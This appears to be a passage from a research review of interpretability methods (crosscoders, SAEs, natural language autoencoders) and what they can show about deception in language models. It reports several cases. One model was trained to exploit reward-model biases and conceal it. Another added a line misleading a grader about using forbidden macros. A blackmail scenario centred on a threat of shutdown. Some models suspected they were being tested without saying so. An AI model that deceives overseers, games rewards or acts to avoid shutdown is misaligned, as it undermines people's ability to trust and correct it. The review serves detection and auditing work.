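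On Gemma 2 2B, most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed the test, while most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's passed. Another experiment supports the distinction. The researchers added latents' contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how much this closed the gap to the real chat model's output. Near the start of a response, the higher-Δ half of the top BatchTopK latents closed 50 percent of the gap, and the other half closed 6 percent. For the L1 crosscoder, a high Δ didn't predict a larger effect.

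The chat-specific latents include one for false statements by the user and several for kinds of requests the model refuses. Minder and colleagues can't say whether these concepts are new or whether fine-tuning only changed when existing ones activate. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) later used BatchTopK crosscoders to avoid the artifacts.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a bias towards shared features in the standard crosscoder design, which means crosscoders can also overstate how much two models have in common. One remedy it tests reserves 10 percent of the latents for shared features. These latents have the same direction in both models and are allowed to be active more often, so the remaining latents can represent features specific to one model.

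*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), which also reserved some latents, found 18,940 shared latents and 910 exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model. It counted a latent as shared if Δ was between 0.3 and 0.7, while Minder and colleagues used 0.4 to 0.6. The reserved latents had nearly identical directions in the two models, as the design requires, but the other shared latents didn't, and some pointed in opposite directions. "Shared" here means that a latent helps reconstruct both models' activations, and the number of shared latents depends partly on the cutoffs.

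### Do models converge on one representation?

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it as the claim that larger and better models approach a single representation of the world's statistical structure, whatever their architecture, task or type of data. The hypothesis concerns how models arrange inputs, so it could be true even if no individual feature in one model had an exact counterpart in another.

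The main evidence that models converge on similar representations was that similarity scores rise with model size and ability. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that two statistical effects account for much of the rise. First, wider networks score higher even when they are unrelated. For random responses to n inputs in p dimensions, CKA, a common similarity measure, is about p/(n + p + 1), so with 1,000 inputs two unrelated networks score 0.29 if they have 400 dimensions and 0.80 if they have 4,000. Second, deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, which raises the best score a researcher can find.

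Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend with model size then largely disappeared for CKA, SVCCA and Procrustes alignment, but remained for measures of whether two models give an input the same nearest neighbours. So larger models increasingly place lions closest to tigers, for example, but don't necessarily become more alike in how far they place lions from cars. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

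Liu and colleagues suggest that superposition explains the difference, because compressing features into fewer dimensions distorts large distances more than it disturbs neighbourhoods. Larger models need less compression, so their scores could rise with size even if their features stayed the same.

Other recent work finds more agreement. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) compared 44 vision and language encoders and found that the directions from one input to another are substantially preserved across them, even where the positions of the inputs differ. Each model also has a component that doesn't align with the others. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the competing hypotheses differ because they use different criteria of agreement, and support this with tests on dozens of pretrained models.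 Whether models converge depends on what has to match, and the evidence is currently best for neighbourhoods.

### Shared text, architecture and method

Researchers might find similar features in different models because the models have all learned the structure of the world. The similarity might also arise because the models were trained on similar text or have similar architectures, or because researchers analysed them in the same way.

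Architecture clearly affects how similar models' representations are. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models had a CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. It concludes that the similarity left after training is a residue of shared architecture and shared data. The result for untrained models does show that CKA can be high without any learning. But the similarity between trained models may not be left over from before training, since training could have replaced the initial similarity with a different one.

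*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that architecture family predicted similarity better than training organization or data source did. It also found some evidence for the influence of text. Three of its four models grouped associated concepts, but only one reliably grouped synonyms that looked different. We would expect this if the models had mainly learned which words occur together. Four models are too few to settle the question, and the study leaves it open.

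The inputs used for the comparison matter as well. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that a representation depends on both the model and the inputs, so the model alone is unlikely to explain why two representations agree. Most of the dictionary comparisons above don't rule out these explanations. The two Pythia models learned from the same text with nearly the same architecture. The three models in the universal SAE had different training objectives, which makes for a better test, but all are vision transformers, and the SAE received each model's activations on the same ImageNet pictures.

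*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that even agreement between models with different architectures and training data would not be enough to show what their representations are about. Philosophers call one version of this difficulty the disjunction problem. If a latent in every model responds to dogs and also to foxes at dusk, the models agree, but it remains unclear whether the latent represents dogs and sometimes activates in error, or represents "dog or fox at dusk". The paper suggests studying how a model uses a representation in a task.

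When SAEs find matching features in two models, the hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that the method produced the match. For example, sufficiently sparse SAEs would find matching latents for blue squares in two models even if both models processed colour and shape separately.

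## What safety claims based on features can rest on

Suppose researchers have labelled one latent in a chat model's SAE "deception" because the texts that activate it most strongly are about lying. An auditor could use the latent to support four claims.

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The latent is active, so the model is being deceptive. | A detector that is accurate on new cases |
| The latent is inactive, so the model is not being deceptive. | A dictionary that covers every form of deception the model represents |
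| Suppressing the latent makes the model more honest. | A causal test in this model |
| The latent can also monitor the next version of the model. | Agreement between the two models, or a new accuracy test |

### Detecting deception

Text about lying can activate the deception latent even when the model is honest, for instance when it summarizes a novel about a swindler. A fair test therefore needs both lies by the model and honest answers about deception, all from transcripts that were not used to choose the latent.

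If lies are rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive, and the latent is active on 90 percent of deceptive responses and 1 percent of the others. Then fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

A latent can be useful for detecting deception without being a canonical unit. The model might have one variable for stating something false and another for leaving something out, while the latent's direction mixes the two. A wider dictionary might well split this latent, but the latent can still detect both kinds of deception. If another training run learns two latents instead, an alarm that goes off when either is active would detect much the same behavior.

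For detection alone, the obvious alternative to a latent is a linear probe. Researchers train a probe on the distinction they want to detect, whereas a latent's direction comes from training the autoencoder to reconstruct activations. Suppose deceptive and honest responses differ on average by four standard deviations along the best direction, with equal noise in all directions. At a threshold that gives 1 percent false alarms, a probe along that direction catches 95 percent of the deceptive responses. A latent whose direction has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the probe's catches only 68 percent, although the usual rule for comparing dictionaries would count the two directions as a match.

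Training a probe to detect deception requires labelled examples, and real cases of a model deceiving someone are scarce. A probe trained on staged cases may learn to detect signs of staging instead of deception.

Shone and Dunlap measured a similar trade-off for neurons. They chose neurons without labels, using the passages that activate each neuron, automatic descriptions, and J-lens readings of what the neuron contributes. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So units chosen without labels are most useful when no labels are available. But harmful text is often recognizable from its wording, so this result is weak evidence that such units can detect lies that read like honest answers.

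### Ruling deception out

An inactive "deception" latent rules out deception only if the model has no other way of representing it. The SAE may have no latent for some forms of deception, because they were rare in the training text or lay in the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Absorption could also leave the latent inactive on, for example, flattery, because a more specific latent covers it. The model may also represent deception at a layer that nobody examined.

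Retraining the SAE fills only some of these gaps. If each run has a one in four chance of learning a feature, ten runs will all miss it 6 percent of the time. If the chance is at most one in twenty, as it is for an unstable feature, all ten will miss it about 60 percent of the time or more. If the concept never occurs in the SAE's training text, more runs on the same text won't help.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports a test in which such a gap mattered. The test examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models (the systems that score a model's answers during training), such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then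 trained it to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

An AI agent then had to find out why the model behaved oddly. An SAE trained on general text had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model bias. It didn't reliably improve the agent's success rate. The model did have the concept of reward-model bias, so inferring its absence from the missing latent would have been a mistake. In an earlier version of the test, agents succeeded with an SAE whose training text included the invented documents. But an auditor can't choose training text to cover a problem that nobody has thought of.

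Behavioural tests can also miss something that is present in a model. Shone and Dunlap examined models after "unlearning", training meant to remove hazardous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and examining the neurons helped to show how.

A narrower claim of absence is easier to support. Suppose a detector catches 60 percent of known deceptive responses and flags none of 1,000 new responses. We can then be 95 percent confident that deception resembling the known cases occurs in less than about 0.5 percent of such responses. This limit holds even if the dictionary is incomplete, but it doesn't cover unfamiliar kinds of deception.

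### Changing behaviour

The texts that activate a latent are a poor guide to its causal effects. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in the May issue of *Circuits Updates*, describe two features from a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents can contribute to several later layers. Both features respond to "green" and promote green-related words. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other did not change it.

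The second feature mostly connected to later features for hex colour codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing this feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue. A test on one prompt can therefore show that a feature has an effect, but it cannot rule out an effect on other prompts.

Goel and colleagues then assembled ten groups of similar-looking features in which only one affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely each was to be the one that did. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and guessing would average 0.5. It scored 0.46 when given the texts that activate each feature most, and 0.45 when also given the words each feature promotes. Adding the later features each one connects to improved the score to 0.36. The cases were chosen to be hard, but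 these are the cases auditors need help with.

Goel and colleagues found the same problem with features related to desperation. They used a scenario in which an AI assistant learns that someone is about to shut it down and that this person is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognizes the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Of the candidate features, only one made the model resort to blackmail when amplified. This feature connected to features for acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for talking about it. The latent labelled "deception" could likewise be about discussing lies rather than telling them. These results are preliminary, but they are a good reason to test a latent before building a monitor or intervention on its label.

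Amplifying the latent would show that its direction can produce deception. To find out whether the model relied on the latent when it lied, researchers would have to suppress the latent during the lie. Both tests need a comparison with disturbances of the same size in random directions, since a large enough disturbance will change almost any answer.

A causal claim doesn't require a canonical unit either. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons' output vectors steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do, so researchers can often control the same behaviour in several ways.

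### Monitoring the next version

If a developer fine-tunes the model, the old latent may still work, because the fine-tuned model starts from the original weights. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons before and after fine-tuning and found that the new behaviour reused functions the neurons already had. The comparison also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in the fine-tuned models.

If the developer trains a new model from scratch, the old direction no longer means anything, and researchers have to look for a counterpart. They may fail to find one even if the new model has the concept, since crosscoders can make a shared concept look exclusive to one model. Even if they find one, the monitor may not work, because the new model may lie in situations where the old one was honest, or represent its lies differently.

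The safest course is to repeat the original accuracy test on the new model. If the monitor passes, it no longer matters much whether the two dictionaries match. A match matters most when there are too few labelled cases to repeat the test, which may often be true of deception.

### Natural language autoencoders in audits

Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release used a newer tool that describes activations in ordinary language. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The verbalizer V turns an activation vector h into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor R turns the text back into a vector. Training reduces

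$$\|h - R(V(h))\|^2 ,$$

so the text has to carry enough information to rebuild the activation. The trained versions explain 60 to 80 percent of the variance. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents them as a response to a weakness of SAEs and attribution graphs, whose output still requires interpretation.

The explanations are easy to read but often wrong in detail. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations were right more often about general themes than about details, and that claims recurring over neighbouring tokens were right more often than isolated ones. But these checks cover only claims about the input text, and nobody can check claims about the model's beliefs this way.

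In one case from the audit, a user gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the auditors had rigged to return 492. Opus 4.6 answered 491 without mentioning the conflict, which looked deceptive. The explanations referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. An attribution graph built from SAE features supported part of this account by showing that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and that this earlier answer influenced the final one more than the tool's output did. The graph did not test whether the model was being deceptive. A monitor that only looked for signs of deception would have flagged this case, and someone would still have had to find out what had happened.

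In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations suggested that the model had inferred early on that the user was a native speaker of that language, so the auditors looked for training examples that paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they found some. This is the strongest kind of check because the training examples exist whether or not the verbalizer is reliable.

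A third case appears in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the report on the model's testing). The model was told not to use macros, but it used one and added a line to its script stating that it hadn't. The explanations described the line as a way to mislead a grader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this kind of reasoning causally, but in Opus 4.6 and on a much simpler task. They asked for an odd number while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. They then edited the explanations so that even numbers were penalized, and steering the model with a vector made from that edit produced more odd answers than steering with a random vector. However, the even-number behaviour was fragile and does not seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

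#### Does the model suspect a test?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for cases where Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the explanation for any of them described the situation as a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 percent of responses were counted as aware. In 7 of those 10, the model never voiced any suspicion.

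For comparison, 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions were flagged as aware, and both were about designing evaluations. With 50 sessions, the true rate could be from 0.5 to 14 percent, so an evaluation with a rate slightly above 5 percent may not differ from normal use. Small errors also add up because one flagged token is enough to flag a whole response. If the grader wrongly flags one explanation in a thousand, about 5 percent of responses will count as aware by mistake.

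Changing the situation provides better evidence. When the researchers made prompts more realistic, the model's measured awareness of being tested fell or stayed the same in all 11 evaluations they tried. It also rose and fell as predicted when they steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested. But I would expect this second result even if the model's beliefs didn't change, because steering adds the idea to the same activations that the verbalizer reads.

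The measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 voiced suspicion more often than the explanations showed it, apparently because they covered only 50 tokens of a response thousands of tokens long. Even the explanations for tokens right next to the voiced suspicion didn't mention it. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a model is unaware of being tested.

The verbalizer did succeed in the test with the invented Oxford study, where the SAE had failed. Agents that used it could discover that the model was exploiting known reward-model biases, even without access to the model's training data. But natural language autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but never the general idea.

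### Why laboratories changed priorities

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) want researchers to work directly on safety problems and measure their progress on tasks with a clear outcome. An earlier update in the team's series was titled *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks*. The motivating example for the new approach comes from Anthropic, where researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from suspecting it was being tested. Nanda (2025) writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering worked better there than more complex methods. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

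Anthropic described a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. The team now favours work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that written reasoning is becoming less informative, since Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without it than earlier Claude models could. Another is the need to investigate why models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

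These reasons are about what safety work needs now, and they don't imply that features are artifacts. Anthropic also kept working on SAEs in 2026. In June, for example, Der, Kamath and Thompson presented turn-averaged SAEs.

Goodfire, where Cammarata works, is more optimistic about understanding whole networks. OpenAI has shown interest in Goodfire's work on neurons. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that the two companies discussed an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

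The change of priorities makes the dispute over features less urgent wherever people can check a result without relying on the tool that produced it. Once the auditors of Opus 4.6 had found the faulty training examples, it no longer mattered whether the verbalizer had described the model's activations faithfully. Faithfulness also doesn't matter for a monitor that keeps catching lies in new transcripts.

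However, many investigations have no such check. Lindsey notes that they often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and a fluent description of a motive may come from the tool rather than the model. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay critical of DeepMind's approach, objects that a verbalizer can hallucinate the thoughts it is meant to monitor, and that no one can trace which part of an activation produced an explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge both problems. A verbalizer is a language model, so it could infer a plausible story from a few clues in the activation, whereas an SAE's encoder is too simple to do that.

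The questions about SAEs therefore apply to verbalizers too. Two verbalizers trained with different seeds might describe the same activation differently. Their style also depends on the Claude Opus 4.5 summaries that Anthropic used to start the training. A verbalizer trained on a randomized network might still write sensible descriptions, just as SAEs trained on randomized networks found readable latents.

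### Evidence to ask for

Suppose a system card reports that a "deception" latent correctly classified 32 of 40 transcripts, half of them honest. If the researchers picked the best of 16,384 latents, they should expect one or two to do that well by chance. They should therefore run the same search on a null model, such as an SAE with random directions or a randomized network, and report its best score too.

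Repeat runs should vary the training text and its order as well as the seed. For a monitor, whether the new dictionaries flag the same transcripts matters more than whether their directions have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the original ones.

A second method is most informative if it would fail for different reasons from the first. Another SAE trained on the same text is therefore a weak check, and a neuron, a probe or the model's training data is a better one. Causal tests should suppress and amplify the latent, compare the effects with those of random directions, and measure whether the model lies more or less, not just whether its wording changes.

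Finally, the latent should be tested on behaviour that wasn't used to choose it, in settings unlike the original 40 transcripts and in the version of the model that people will use. Comparing it with a linear probe and a simple text classifier on the same cases would show whether the latent adds anything.
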